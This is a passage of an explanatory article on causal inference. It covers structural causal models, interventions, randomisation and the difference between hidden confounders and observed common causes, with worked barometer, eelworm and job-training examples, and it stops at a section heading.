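# Hidden confounders and observed common causes in causal models

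## Causal models, observation and intervention

Causal inference is the branch of statistics that studies how changing one quantity would affect another. This is difficult because two quantities can be correlated without either affecting the other, when a third causes both. *Causal Inference in Clinical Research* (Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an imaginary study in which people with healthy gums own more bookshelves than people with gum disease. The difference persists in larger samples. Socioeconomic position explains it, since people with more money and schooling buy more books and take better care of their teeth.

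Socioeconomic position is here a common cause of the other two variables. When a study records a common cause of a treatment and an outcome, it is called an observed common cause, and statisticians can calculate its contribution to the association and remove it. A common cause that the study does not record is a hidden confounder. Its contribution stays in the association, and in general more data of the same kind will not separate it out. Explaining why requires some formal tools, most of which come from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who in the 1990s combined the equation systems of economics and social science with graph theory.

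### Equations, graph and distribution

The central object is the structural causal model. In the definition now in use, given in *Gateways to Tractability for Satisfiability in Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2025), a model consists of a set of observed variables, a set of exogenous terms, one function for each observed variable, and a probability distribution over the exogenous terms. The model explains the observed variables, and the data record them. The exogenous terms stand for all other influences, which the model does not explain and the data do not record. Each function takes as inputs some exogenous terms and some of the observed variables that come earlier in a fixed order, so no variable can cause itself, even indirectly.

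A standard example, which Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) takes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, concerns a barometer. When the air pressure drops, the column of mercury falls, and shortly afterwards a storm breaks. Let L = 1 on days when the pressure drops, B = 1 when the mercury falls and S = 1 when a storm follows, and suppose that a weather station records all three. A small model of the situation might be:

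L = W

B = L × (1 − J)

S = L × M

The exogenous term W equals 1 when the wider weather system lowers the pressure, J equals 1 when the barometer jams, and M equals 1 when the air is moist enough for a storm. For the calculation, suppose these three are independent and equal 1 with probabilities 0.2, 0.1 and 0.8, respectively.

The equals sign in a causal model's equations has a direction. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, gives the example of a disease of severity x and a symptom of severity y = βx + u. Rearranging this equation gives x = (y − u)/β, which seems to suggest that the symptom causes the disease. In the 1920s, the geneticist Sewall Wright dealt with this problem by adding a diagram to such equations, with arrows from causes to effects.

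The graph of a model has a point for each observed variable and an arrow into it from every observed variable in its equation. The barometer model has an arrow from L to B and another from L to S, but none between B and S. A missing arrow is a stronger assumption than an arrow, which only allows for an influence of unspecified size. Leaving out the arrow from B to S means assuming that the mercury has no direct influence on the weather. The graph does not show the form of the equations.

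The equations also yield a distribution over the observed variables. The values of the exogenous terms determine the value of every observed variable, so the probabilities of the exogenous terms determine the probabilities of the patterns that the weather station records.

| Pressure drops (L) | Mercury falls (B) | Storm (S) | Exogenous terms | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | W = 0 | 0.800 |
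| 1 | 1 | 1 | W = 1, J = 0, M = 1 | 0.144 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | W = 1, J = 0, M = 0 | 0.036 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | W = 1, J = 1, M = 1 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | W = 1, J = 1, M = 0 | 0.004 |

Someone with unlimited logbooks could learn the probabilities of the five patterns. The logbooks would not contain the equations or the exogenous terms.

### Chains, forks and colliders

An analyst can work out from the graph alone which variables can be associated. This depends on how the arrows meet at the variables between them, and on whether the analyst conditions on those intermediate variables, that is, looks only at cases in which they have some particular value.

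In a chain, the middle variable passes influence from the first variable to the last, and conditioning on it blocks the association between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes a gas grill on which the knob sets the gas level and the gas level sets the height of the flame. The knob's position and the flame's height are associated, but among grills with the gas level at medium, the knob's position gives no further information about the flame.

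In a fork, the middle variable causes both of the others, as air pressure causes both the mercury's fall and the storms. In the table, storms follow on 80 per cent of the days when the mercury falls (0.144 out of 0.180) and on about 2 per cent of the days when it does not (0.016 out of 0.820). Among only the days when the pressure drops, storms follow on 80 per cent whether the mercury falls or the barometer jams (0.016 out of 0.020), so the association disappears. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach called this "screening off". It requires recording the common cause finely enough. If pressure varies by degrees and the log has only "high" or "low", the mercury still carries some information about how low the pressure went, and part of the association remains.

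A collider is a middle variable that both arrows point into, and conditioning on it can create an association instead of removing one. Suppose that ear infections and throat infections occur independently, and that either can send a person to an ear, nose and throat clinic. The two are not associated in the general population, but *Inferring Causal Relationships Between Risk Factors and Outcomes* points out that they are associated among the clinic's patients, because a patient with healthy ears is more likely to have come about the throat. Pearl gives an example with two coins. Both are tossed, and someone who has seen them reports that at least one shows tails. The chance that the second coin shows tails is now two in three. It rises to certainty if the first coin is heads and falls to a half if the first is tails. Neither coin affects the other, and they are associated only because of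 the report on their joint result. Conditioning on an effect of the collider can also create an association, so selecting people who hold a bill from the clinic would link the two infections too.

Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, combines these cases into one test, called d-separation (the "d" is for "directional"). A path between two variables is any run of arrows joining them, whichever way the arrows point. A set of variables Z blocks a path if either of these holds:

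- the path contains a variable that is not a collider on it and that belongs to Z;
- the path contains a collider such that neither it nor any of its effects belongs to Z.

If Z blocks every path between X and Y, then X and Y are independent given Z, whatever the functions and probabilities in the model. This holds for graphs like the barometer's, in which the exogenous terms are independent and each enters only one equation. An exogenous term that enters two equations opens another path between the variables those equations determine, and the graph must include that path.

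An open path between two variables allows an association but does not guarantee one, because influences along two paths may cancel. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a gene that codes for a protein and also suppresses a second gene coding for the same protein. Whether the first gene is active may then make no difference to whether the protein is present, even though that gene has a causal role.

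### Observation and intervention

A falling column of mercury in a barometer is good evidence of a storm, but forcing the mercury down does not cause one. The conditional probability P(S = 1 | B = 1), which is 0.8 in the model, is the probability of a storm on days when the mercury falls on its own. The probability of a storm when someone forces the mercury down is a different quantity. Ordinary probability notation has no way to express this intervention, which Pearl writes as do(B = 1).

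The calculation is mechanical. Delete the equation for B, write B = 1 in its place, and leave the other equations and the distribution of the exogenous terms as they were:

L = W

B = 1

S = L × M

A storm now requires W = 1 and M = 1, so P(S = 1 | do(B = 1)) = 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Forcing the mercury to stay up also gives 0.16, which is the overall probability of a storm. The intervention removes the arrow from L to B in the graph, so the position of the mercury is no longer evidence about the pressure. Pearl credits the idea of representing an intervention by deleting an equation to the economists Robert Strotz and Herman Wold, who proposed it in 1960.

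The causal effect of X on Y is the way the distribution P(y | do(x)) changes with x. Setting the mercury to a different level does not change the probability of a storm, so the mercury has no causal effect on the storm, however strongly the two are associated. For the pressure and the storm, the interventional and observational probabilities are equal. For example, the probability of a storm is 0.8 whether the pressure is forced down or observed to drop.

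Pearl's derivation shows when P(y | x) and P(y | do(x)) are equal. Let the outcome be Y = f(X, U), where U is an exogenous term. Under do(x), the outcome is f(x, U), with U distributed as it is in the whole population. Among cases in which X happened to equal x, the outcome has the same form, but U is distributed as it is in those cases. If U is independent of X, the two distributions of U are the same, so P(y | x) = P(y | do(x)). If U and X are dependent, the two probabilities may differ. Pearl stresses that this dependence does not change the causal effect and only makes it harder to estimate from records. In the barometer example, the surplus association runs along the path B ← L → S, which is called a back-door path because it begins with an arrow into B.

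Sometimes the result of an intervention can come out of the records without any knowledge of the equations. The graph of the barometer model allows its distribution to split into one factor per variable, each conditional on that variable's direct causes:

P(l, b, s) = P(l) × P(b | l) × P(s | l)

Intervening on B removes B's own factor and leaves the rest alone:

P(l, s | do(b)) = P(l) × P(s | l)

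Both remaining factors are frequencies that could be calculated from the weather station's records. Removing a factor in this way works for every graph in which the exogenous terms are independent. It fails when a direct cause of the treatment is missing from the data, because the factor to be removed cannot then be calculated.

Using conditional probabilities to predict the effects of an intervention can lead to bad decisions. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, Cheryl has a potassium deficiency on a fifth of days and cannot feel it. The deficiency raises the probability that she eats a banana from 0.1 to 0.9, and raises the probability of a migraine by the same amount. She therefore gets migraines on about 65 per cent of the days when she eats a banana and 12 per cent of the others. If a banana is worth 1 unit to her and a migraine is worth −20, these conditional probabilities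 give eating a banana an expected value of about −12, against −2.4 for not eating one. But the probability of a migraine is 0.26 under both do(banana) and do(no banana), so eating one is actually better, at −4.2 against −5.2. The entry adds the reservation that if Cheryl knows she is intervening, she should regard the arrow from deficiency to banana as already removed, in which case conditional probabilities also give her the right answer.

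Many statisticians and epidemiologists write the same quantities as potential outcomes, a notation that goes back to Jerzy Neyman in 1923 and Donald Rubin in 1974. Each person has a potential outcome Y(x) for every value x of the treatment. For a drug, Y(1) is the patient's outcome with the drug and Y(0) is the same patient's outcome without it. Researchers can observe only one of the two for each patient. The average effect of the drug is the average of Y(1) − Y(0) over the population. In a structural model, Y(x) is the value that the equation for Y gives when X is set to x, so P(Y(x) = y) equals P(y | do(x)).

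### Randomisation

A randomised experiment does in practice what deleting an equation does in a causal model. Nielsen's *If correlation doesn't imply causation, then what does?* uses the example of smoking and lung cancer, where tobacco companies and some eminent statisticians suggested that a hidden factor, perhaps a gene, might cause both the craving and the disease. If an experimenter could make people smoke or abstain according to a coin toss, smoking (X) would depend on the coin instead of on the gene, upbringing, income and much else. The original equation for X would no longer apply, and all the arrows into X from its former causes would be removed.

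Because the coin alone determines who smokes, it removes the arrows into smoking from all other causes, including those nobody has measured or thought of. The argument therefore doesn't require a list of these arrows. The coin shares no cause with cancer and affects cancer only through smoking, so the cancer rate among those assigned to smoke estimates P(cancer | do(smoking)). In potential-outcomes notation, the coin makes X independent of Y(0) and Y(1).

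Ronald Fisher, one of the statisticians who proposed the smoking gene, is also the statistician most closely associated with randomisation. He thought its great advantage was that it frees the experimenter from worrying about "the innumerable causes by which his data may be disturbed", in a passage quoted in *Fisher, Statistics, and Randomization* (Zhao, 2022). *The origin of randomization* recounts that the philosopher Ian Hacking thought the same advantage explained why randomisation caught on early in psychical research, where nothing was known and nobody could make an intelligent guess at what else might affect the results. In 1912, for example, the Stanford psychologist John Coover ran telepathy trials in which chance decided whether the sender looked at the card at all.

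Randomising treatment cuts the arrows into it, but makes the two groups alike only on average over all possible allocations, not necessarily in any one trial. Senn (2020), in *Randomisation is not about balance, nor about homogeneity but about randomness*, compares a study in which each patient served as his or her own control with one that compared different patients. The within-patient study had only about twice as much data (142 observations against 74), but the variance of its estimate was more than thirty times smaller. Comparing patients with themselves balances some 20,000 genes and a whole life history, which random allocation between patients does not balance by design. Senn nevertheless holds that the between-patient analysis is valid. Any remaining imbalance is due to chance, so it favours neither treatment systematically, and a properly calculated margin of error allows for it.

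Random assignment removes the arrows into a treatment only if it alone sets the treatment. If researchers give regular cash payments to randomly chosen parolees to learn whether income reduces reoffending, the payments change income without fully determining it. Savings, job training and help from relatives still affect income, so the arrows from them into income stay in place.

Researchers often can't assign a treatment at random. Pearl's 1995 paper opens with an example from the statistician William Cochran, in which soil fumigants are meant to raise oat yields by killing eelworms. The farmers insist on choosing which plots to fumigate, and they base their choice on last year's eelworm population, which nobody has measured and which is strongly correlated with this year's.

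## What makes a common cause observed or hidden

If someone had counted last year's eelworms on Cochran's plots, a statistician could compare fumigated and unfumigated plots that had similar counts. Counting the eelworms would not have changed how they influenced the farmers and the soil. Whether a common cause is observed or hidden therefore depends on what people record as well as on what causes what, and the definitions have to account for both.

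### Private and shared terms

Suppose that a treatment X and an outcome Y have a common cause. It is an observed common cause if the model has an equation for it and the data have a column for it. A hidden confounder U has neither. It is an exogenous term that enters the equations of both X and Y:

X = f(U, E)

Y = g(X, U, F)

Like U, the terms E and F are exogenous and unrecorded in the data. But E and F are private terms because each enters only one equation, while U is shared.

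Every realistic model has private terms, because no study records everything that influences its variables. In the barometer model, the jamming of the instrument and the moisture of the air are both private. In Pearl's 1995 paper, the analyst can leave such disturbances out of the graph if they are independent of one another. If the analyst judges that a disturbance influences two or more variables, it must enter the analysis as a latent (unmeasured) variable with its own point in the graph. The analyst has to rely on judgement because the data don't record the disturbance. For example, an agronomist adds last year's eelworms to the graph because she knows how farmers choose their plots.

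A model is Markovian if its exogenous terms are independent and each enters only one equation. In every such model, a variable is independent of all the variables it does not affect, given its direct causes. This is the Markov condition, which gives the model its name. *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2008) calls a model semi-Markovian if its exogenous terms are independent and each enters at most two equations. Semi-Markovian models can therefore contain hidden confounders, unlike Markovian models.

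### Deleting a column

The same common cause can change from observed to hidden without any change in the world. In the barometer model, the wider weather system (W) enters only the equation for the drop in pressure, L = W, and L in turn enters the equations for the mercury (B) and the storm (S). W is therefore private, like the jamming of the barometer (J) and the moisture of the air (M). Now suppose that the weather station loses its pressure log. L no longer has a column, so the analyst removes it from the model by putting its equation into the other two:

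B = W × (1 − J)

S = W × M

W now enters two equations instead of one, so the model has changed from Markovian to semi-Markovian. The remaining logbooks show four patterns.

| Mercury falls (B) | Storm (S) | Exogenous terms | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | W = 0, or W = 1 with J = 1 and M = 0 | 0.804 |
| 1 | 1 | W = 1, J = 0, M = 1 | 0.144 |
| 1 | 0 | W = 1, J = 0, M = 0 | 0.036 |
| 0 | 1 | W = 1, J = 1, M = 1 | 0.016 |

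Neither B nor S has a direct cause among the remaining variables, so if the Markov condition still held, they would be independent. The mercury would then fall before a storm on 0.18 × 0.16, or about 3 per cent, of all days, but it does so on 14.4 per cent. *Testing Causal Models with Hidden Variables in Polynomial Delay via Conditional Independencies* (2024) states more generally that, in a semi-Markovian graph, a variable's observed direct causes are not enough to separate it from the variables it does not affect.

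The smaller model still gives the right answers about interventions. Forcing the mercury down doesn't change S = W × M, so the probability of a storm is still 0.16. *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models* (Bongers, Peters and colleagues, 2016) proves that substituting out a variable leaves the distribution of the remaining variables unchanged, both under observation and under any intervention on them. This holds in all models without feedback loops and in many with them. But the analyst can no longer work out 0.16 from the logbooks, because the calculation in the larger model used the frequency of pressure drops and the frequency of storms after them, and the station no longer has either number.

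Conversely, Bongers and colleagues show that an analyst can turn any exogenous term into a variable with its own equation and node in the graph, and that substituting this variable out again gives back the original model. So a model with a shared exogenous term and a model with an extra, unrecorded variable describe the same situation.

### Three notations

Authors represent hidden confounders in three ways. In one of these, used in Pearl's 1995 diagrams, solid circles mark measured quantities, hollow circles mark unmeasured ones, and dashed arrows lead out of the hollow circles. If pressure is not recorded in the barometer example, the diagram has a hollow circle for pressure (W), with dashed arrows to the barometer reading (B) and the storm (S).

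Other authors leave out the hollow circle and join B and S directly by an edge with an arrowhead at each end, B ↔ S. Tian and Pearl (2002) introduce this bidirected edge in *On the Testable Implications of Causal Models with Hidden Variables* as shorthand for B ← W → S. The test for blocked paths still applies, with a bidirected edge counting as an arrowhead at both ends. In X → M ↔ Y, for example, M is a collider, and conditioning on it opens the path.

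The third notation has no graph and is common in economics and the social sciences. Suppose that C, X and Y follow linear equations with independent private terms N₁, N₂ and N₃:

C = N₁

X = gC + N₂

Y = aX + dC + N₃

If nobody records C, substituting it out leaves

X = E, where E = gN₁ + N₂

Y = aX + F, where F = dN₁ + N₃

The error terms E and F both contain N₁, so they are correlated. Their covariance is g × d × var(N₁), which is zero only if N₁ does not vary or C has no effect on one of the two variables. Writing Y = aX + F and stating that the errors of X and Y are correlated therefore describes the same model as drawing X ↔ Y. Conversely, correlated errors can always be formally rewritten as a common cause, by treating the pair (E, F) as a single term that enters both equations. Philosophers disagree about whether a real common cause must lie behind the correlation.

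Two-headed edges do not always have this meaning. Some authors use ancestral graphs, in which an arrow from A to B means only that A causes B, directly or indirectly. *Causal invariance in graphical models with latent variables* (Borriero, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) compares the two conventions on a model in which Z causes X, X causes Y, and X and Y share a hidden confounder. In the notation used here, the graph has Z → X, X → Y and X ↔ Y. The ancestral graph replaces X ↔ Y with Z → Y, although Z influences Y only through X. Both graphs allow the same patterns of independence, but only the first shows the direct causes of Y.

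### Latent projection

Substituting variables out by hand is tedious in a large model, and the analyst often doesn't know the equations anyway. Latent projection does the same job on the graph alone. Tian and Pearl take the procedure from Thomas Verma, who published it in 1993. It starts from a graph with observed and hidden variables and builds a new one:

- Keep every observed variable and every arrow between two observed variables.
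- If a chain of arrows leads from X to Y and every variable between them is hidden, add the arrow X → Y.
- If some hidden variable has a chain of arrows to X and another to Y, and every variable along the way is hidden, add the edge X ↔ Y.

Two variables can end up with both an arrow and a bidirected edge between them.

Pearl's full graph of the eelworm problem has five measured variables: fumigation (X), oat yield (Y), and the eelworm population before treatment (Z1), after treatment (Z2) and at the end of the season (Z3). The two unmeasured variables are last year's eelworm population (Z0) and the population of birds and other predators (P). The arrows between measured variables run from X to Z2 and Y, from Z1 to Z2, from Z2 to Z3 and Y, and from Z3 to Y. Z0 influences the farmers' choice of whether to fumigate (X), as well as Z1 and P. P influences Z3 because predators eat the eelworms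 that survive treatment.

The six arrows between measured variables stay. No chain of arrows leads from one measured variable to another through a hidden one, so the second rule adds nothing. (If the fumigant also poisoned birds, the chain X → P → Z3 would lead the rule to add an arrow from X to Z3.) Z0 reaches X and Z1 directly and Z3 through the predators, so the third rule adds the bidirected edges X ↔ Z1, X ↔ Z3 and Z1 ↔ Z3. The yield Y gets no bidirected edge because every arrow into it comes from a measured variable, so any path to Y from Z0 or P passes through one.

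Evans (2014) proves in *Graphs for margins of Bayesian networks* that an analyst can remove the hidden variables in any order, and that intervening before projecting gives the same result as intervening after. For example, if a researcher assigned the fumigants at random, this would remove every edge with an arrowhead into X, including X ↔ Z1 and X ↔ Z3. The only bidirected edge left would be Z1 ↔ Z3.

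Hidden variables may themselves have observed causes. In the gum disease example, the study might record the wealth of each person's parents but not the person's own socioeconomic position. Parental wealth influences that position, which influences both bookshelves and gums. The projection has arrows from parental wealth to bookshelves and to gums, and a bidirected edge between bookshelves and gums. Evans proves that this step doesn't change the model of the observed variables. Parental wealth accounts for part of a person's position, and everything else that shaped the position becomes the shared exogenous term. This is why a hidden confounder can be defined as an exogenous term, even though most hidden causes have causes of their own.

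### Terms that enter three equations

The eelworm graph also shows a weakness of bidirected edges. Last year's population influences X, Z1 and Z3, but projecting it out leaves three separate bidirected edges. The projection would look the same if each pair of these variables had its own independent hidden cause.

Evans gives an example in which the difference matters. Three variables are always equal, and they are 0 half the time and 1 half the time. A single hidden coin that sets all three variables can produce this, but three hidden terms that each influence only two of them cannot. To see why, let X1 and X2 share the term U, X1 and X3 share V, and X2 and X3 share T. Once U is fixed, nothing else links X1 and X2, so they can always agree only if U alone determines both. By the same argument, V alone determines X1. Since U and V are independent, X1 could then never vary.

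Pearl and Verma wrote in 1992 that every hidden variable can be assumed to have exactly two effects. Evans finds that this is correct for independences between the variables but too restrictive for the distribution as a whole, as the example shows. He uses an edge that can join three or more variables at once, because adding more kinds of edge between two variables would not be enough. Ten observed variables form 45 pairs, so there are 2⁴⁵ ways to place bidirected edges among them. They also form 252 groups of five, and each group may or may not have its own hidden cause, which gives at least 2²⁵² different models.

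The ordinary projection is enough to determine which causal effects are identified. Shpitser (2023) notes in *When does the ID algorithm fail?* that if two graphs with hidden variables have the same projection, the same causal effects are identified in both. An analyst who splits Z0 into three pairs may therefore allow too few distributions, but will still be right about whether the effect of the fumigants can be identified from the data.

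### Hard cases

Many hidden causes do not confound. A weather station may not record moist air, which determines whether a storm follows a drop in pressure, but moist air influences only the storm. Evans proves that an unrecorded cause with a single effect can go into that effect's private term without changing the possible distributions. Such a cause makes the outcome harder to predict but does not bias the comparison between treated and untreated. A hidden variable that lies between treatment and outcome does not bias it either. If a drug prevents strokes by lowering blood pressure, and nobody measures blood pressure, the projection has an arrow from the drug to strokes. Borriero and colleagues likewise distinguish a hidden mediator, X → H → Y, which becomes an arrow, from a hidden confounder, X ← H → Y, which becomes a bidirected edge.

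Last year's eelworms (Z0) are a less obvious case. They influence the farmers' choice of plots and, through this year's eelworms, the yield, so they are an unmeasured common cause of treatment and outcome. But they do not enter the equation for the yield, and the projection has no edge X ↔ Y. By the definition above, Z0 is a hidden confounder of X and Z1 and of X and Z3, but not of X and Y. This matters because Pearl shows that the five measured variables are enough to estimate the total effect of the fumigants on yields. He adds that a hidden confounder of Z3 and Y would make this impossible, but one of Z2 and Y would not. The result also depends on the eelworm counts from soil samples taken before treatment, after treatment and at the end of the season. Without them, the analyst would have to substitute Z1, Z2 and Z3 out of the equations, and Z0 would then enter the equation for Y as well.

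People may know how a common cause works and still not have it in their data. *Modular Learning of Deep Causal Generative Models for High-dimensional Causal Inference* (Rahman and Kocaoglu, 2024) describes a dataset of Covid symptoms, chest X-rays and pneumonia diagnoses from hospitals in two cities of different wealth. The city may affect how likely people are to fall ill and how well trained their doctors are, but the dataset leaves it out to protect patients' privacy. The city is therefore an observed common cause for a hospital administrator with the full records, but a hidden confounder for a researcher who downloads the dataset, even if she has read how it affects the other variables. She can use that knowledge to decide where to put the bidirected edge, and perhaps for other purposes, such as guessing how strong the confounding is.

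Measurement error makes a common cause harder to classify, because the data include a column labelled with the cause's name. Suppose the weather station measures pressure with a faulty gauge that is wrong on one day in ten, at random. The column then contains the gauge reading, which is an effect of the pressure, and the pressure itself has no column. In the model, the gauge reading has its own equation and the pressure remains a hidden confounder of the mercury and the storm. Conditioning on the reading does not block the path between them through the pressure. Among days when the gauge shows a drop, storms follow 80 per cent of the time if the mercury falls and only about 15 per cent of the time if it does not. If the data contained the true pressure, both figures would be 80 per cent among days when it dropped.

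### Causal sufficiency

Many methods assume causal sufficiency, which means that the variables they use have no hidden confounders. *Hidden Variables*, a chapter of the textbook *Elements of Causal Inference* by Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf, defines a set of variables as causally sufficient if no variable outside the set causes more than one variable in it. Peters et al. point out that this definition makes sense only relative to some larger set, because one has to say which outside variables count.

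Taken literally, the condition is so strict that even the full barometer model would fail it, because the weather system W influences pressure, mercury and storm but is not in the model's set of variables. A note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy relaxes the condition so that the set needs to include only the closest common causes. A closest common cause of two variables has a path to each of them, and the two paths share no other variable. The paths from W to the mercury and to the storm both pass through the pressure, so W is not a closest common cause of the two and the analyst may leave it out.

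Causal sufficiency allows an analyst to use a Markovian model. Spirtes's *Variable Definition and Causal Inference* states the Markov condition only for sets of variables without hidden common causes, and counts the condition as one of the two main assumptions behind causal inference with graphs. Researchers often assume causal sufficiency for convenience. Rahman and Kocaoglu call this assumption a major limitation of several neural networks that others have built to simulate interventions, and they regard semi-Markovian models as more practical.

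A causally insufficient set of variables can still be enough to predict the effects of interventions correctly. *Hidden Variables* has an example in which a hidden number Z is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3. The treatment X goes up by 1 if Z is at least 2, and the outcome Y goes up by 1 if Z is odd. Z causes both, so X and Y are causally insufficient. But whether Z is at least 2 gives no information about whether it is odd, so an analyst who ignored Z would still predict the effect of every intervention correctly. The chapter uses the term "interventionally sufficient" for sets of variables that allow such correct predictions. Causal sufficiency guarantees interventional sufficiency, but not the reverse.

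The example also shows that a bidirected edge, like an arrow, allows a dependence without guaranteeing one. A graph of the hidden Z with arrows to X and Y looks the same whether or not Z splits into two independent parts, one affecting X and the other Y, so the graph cannot show whether such a split exists. In practice, without a specific reason to expect a split, the safe assumption is that a term in two equations makes them dependent.

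### The economists' use of "exogenous"

In a causal model, a variable is endogenous if it has an equation and exogenous if it does not. Economists use these words differently. In econometrics, a regressor (a variable on the right-hand side of a regression) is endogenous if it is correlated with the error term and exogenous if it is not. Textbooks usually attribute this correlation to omitted variables, errors in measuring the regressor, or simultaneity, which means that the outcome also influences the regressor. Hidden confounders are omitted variables.

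A variable can be exogenous in one sense and endogenous in the other. A treatment that researchers assign by tossing a coin is exogenous to an economist, although a causal model has an equation for it. The mercury in the barometer has an equation in both versions of the model, so it is always endogenous in the causal sense. In the economists' sense, the answer depends on whether the pressure was logged. If the regression includes the pressure, the error contains only the moisture of the air, which is independent of the mercury, so the mercury is exogenous. Without the pressure log, the error also contains the weather system, so the mercury is endogenous.

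"Error term" also has two meanings, one statistical and one causal. If an analyst fits a straight line that predicts storms from the mercury alone, the slope is 0.78, and least squares makes the prediction errors uncorrelated with the mercury in every dataset. In the causal equation for storms, the mercury has a slope of zero, and the error consists of everything that produces storms, including the weather system that also moves the mercury. Forcing the mercury down would show the zero slope. The mercury is endogenous only with respect to this causal error. Chen and Pearl (2013), in *Regression and Causation*, examined six influential econometrics textbooks, whose positions ranged from denying that regression equations have any causal content to partly accepting it. None had a notation that distinguished the causal error from the statistical one.

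## How a common cause biases an association, and how adjustment removes the bias

In the barometer example, the mercury has no effect on storms, so the whole association between them comes from the pressure. More often, a treatment has some effect of its own, and a common cause makes that effect look larger or smaller than it is. The difference between treated and untreated cases then combines the treatment's effect with the bias from the common cause.

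### A worked example

Suppose that a town offers its unemployed residents a training course. Let X = 1 for residents who take it, Y = 1 for those who have a job a year later, and C = 1 for those with a driving licence. Half of the residents have a licence. The course takes place outside the town, so 80 per cent of the licence holders take it and only 20 per cent of the others. Many local jobs also involve driving, and the probability of having a job is

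P(Y = 1) = 0.2 + 0.1X + 0.4C

The course therefore raises anyone's chance of a job by 0.10, and a licence raises it by 0.40. The expected numbers among 1,000 residents are as follows.

| Licence (C) | Course (X) | Residents | With a job | Share with a job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 400 | 280 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 60 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 30 | 0.30 |
| 0 | 0 | 400 | 80 | 0.20 |

Of the 500 people who took the course, 310 (0.62) have a job, compared with 140 (0.28) of the 500 who did not. The difference is 0.34, more than three times the true effect of 0.1. The excess of 0.24 comes from the licences. In the group that took the course, 80 per cent have a licence, compared with 20 per cent in the other group. A licence adds 0.4 to the chance of a job, so this difference of 0.6 in the share with a licence contributes 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.

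We can also find the same number by asking what would have happened if the town had cancelled the course. The 500 people who took it would then have had jobs at a rate of 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.52, while the rate for the others would still have been 0.28. *Confounding and Collapsibility in Causal Inference* (Greenland, Robins and Pearl, 1999) defines confounding as this kind of gap between two groups under the same treatment. The observed difference is the effect on the people treated (0.62 − 0.52 = 0.10) plus the gap that would have existed without the course (0.52 − 0.28 = 0.24).

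They define confounding without referring to common causes, and two groups can differ in many causes of the outcome without any confounding if the effects of those differences happen to cancel out. Confounding also depends on the outcome. A comparison of two groups of breast cancer patients may be confounded for survival after five years, but the three authors note that it should not be confounded for survival after 200 years, because no treatment is likely to raise that above zero.

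### Seeing and doing

The general formula rests on two things that an intervention on X leaves alone, which Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, use to derive it. If the town made everyone take the course, the same number of people would have licences as before. The chance of a job for a person with a given licence status and a given choice of course would not change either. The intervention changes only the link between licences and the course, which disappears. The probability of the outcome under the intervention is therefore

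P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, c) × P(c)

where the sum runs over the values of C. Among people who happened to have X = x, the rules of probability give

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, c) × P(c | x)

The two formulas differ only in how they weight the levels of C. Subtracting one from the other gives the difference between seeing and doing:

P(y | x) − P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, c) × [P(c | x) − P(c)]

The difference is zero if the treatment is independent of C, because P(c | x) then equals P(c). It is also zero if C makes no difference to the outcome once X is fixed, because the terms in square brackets add up to zero. C can therefore bias the association only if it is linked to both the treatment and the outcome.

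Plecko and Bareinboim (2023), in *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations*, call this quantity the experimental spurious effect. In the example, it is 0.62 − 0.50 = 0.12 for people who took the course and 0.28 − 0.40 = −0.12 for those who did not. They prove that the observed difference always equals the causal effect plus the spurious effect for the first group minus that for the second, which here is 0.10 + 0.12 − (−0.12) = 0.34.

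If C shifts the outcome by the same amount whether or not a person is treated, the bias simplifies to that amount multiplied by the difference in the average of C between the two groups, as in 0.4 × 0.6. Jung, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects*, explain why the bias remains even in this case. The contribution of C cancels when one compares a person's two potential outcomes, but nobody can observe both. It does not cancel when one compares the two groups, because they contain different proportions of people with each value of C.

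### Omitted-variable bias, derived twice

The linear equations of the previous section give the same result when C is an observed variable and when it is absorbed into the error terms. With C in the model, the equations are

C = N₁

X = gC + N₂

Y = aX + dC + N₃

The causal effect of X is a. An analyst who fits a straight line that predicts Y from X alone gets the slope cov(X, Y) / var(X). Putting the equation for Y into the covariance gives

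cov(X, Y) = a × var(X) + d × cov(X, C)

because N₃ is unrelated to X. Since cov(X, C) is g × var(C), the slope is

a + d × g × var(C) / var(X)

Now suppose that nobody recorded C. Substituting it out, as in the previous section, leaves X = E and Y = aX + F, with correlated errors E and F. The covariance of X and Y is now a × var(X) + cov(E, F), so the slope is

a + cov(E, F) / var(X)

The covariance of the errors is g × d × var(N₁), and N₁ is C, so the bias is the same as before. In the training example, g is 0.6, d is 0.4, and C and X both have variance 0.25. In the first version, the bias is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.25 / 0.25 = 0.24. In the second, the errors have a covariance of 0.06, so the bias is 0.06 / 0.25 = 0.24.

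A model can contain both observed and hidden common causes. In an example from *Linear Models* (Pearl, 2013), where all variables are rescaled to have variance 1, the association between treatment and outcome is the sum of the treatment's effect α, a contribution βγ from an observed common cause, and a contribution from correlated errors. Adjusting for the observed cause removes βγ but not the contribution of the correlated errors, so α cannot be calculated.

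Econometricians call this omitted-variable bias. They compare a "long" regression, which includes C, with a "short" one, which leaves it out. The coefficient on X in the short regression equals the one in the long regression plus the product of C's coefficient in the long regression and the slope of a line that predicts C from X. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician David Cox named this result Cochran's formula, after a 1938 paper by the Cochran of the eelworm example, and a special case appeared in Fisher's work in 1925. The textbook stresses that the formula is pure linear algebra, so it holds exactly for the coefficients fitted to any dataset, whatever the causal relationships. The product equals the short regression's bias only if the long regression's coefficient on X is the causal effect.

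The second number in the product measures how much C differs between cases with different values of X, not the effect of C on X. The two are equal in the example (both 0.6) only because C and X have the same variance.

### The direction of the bias

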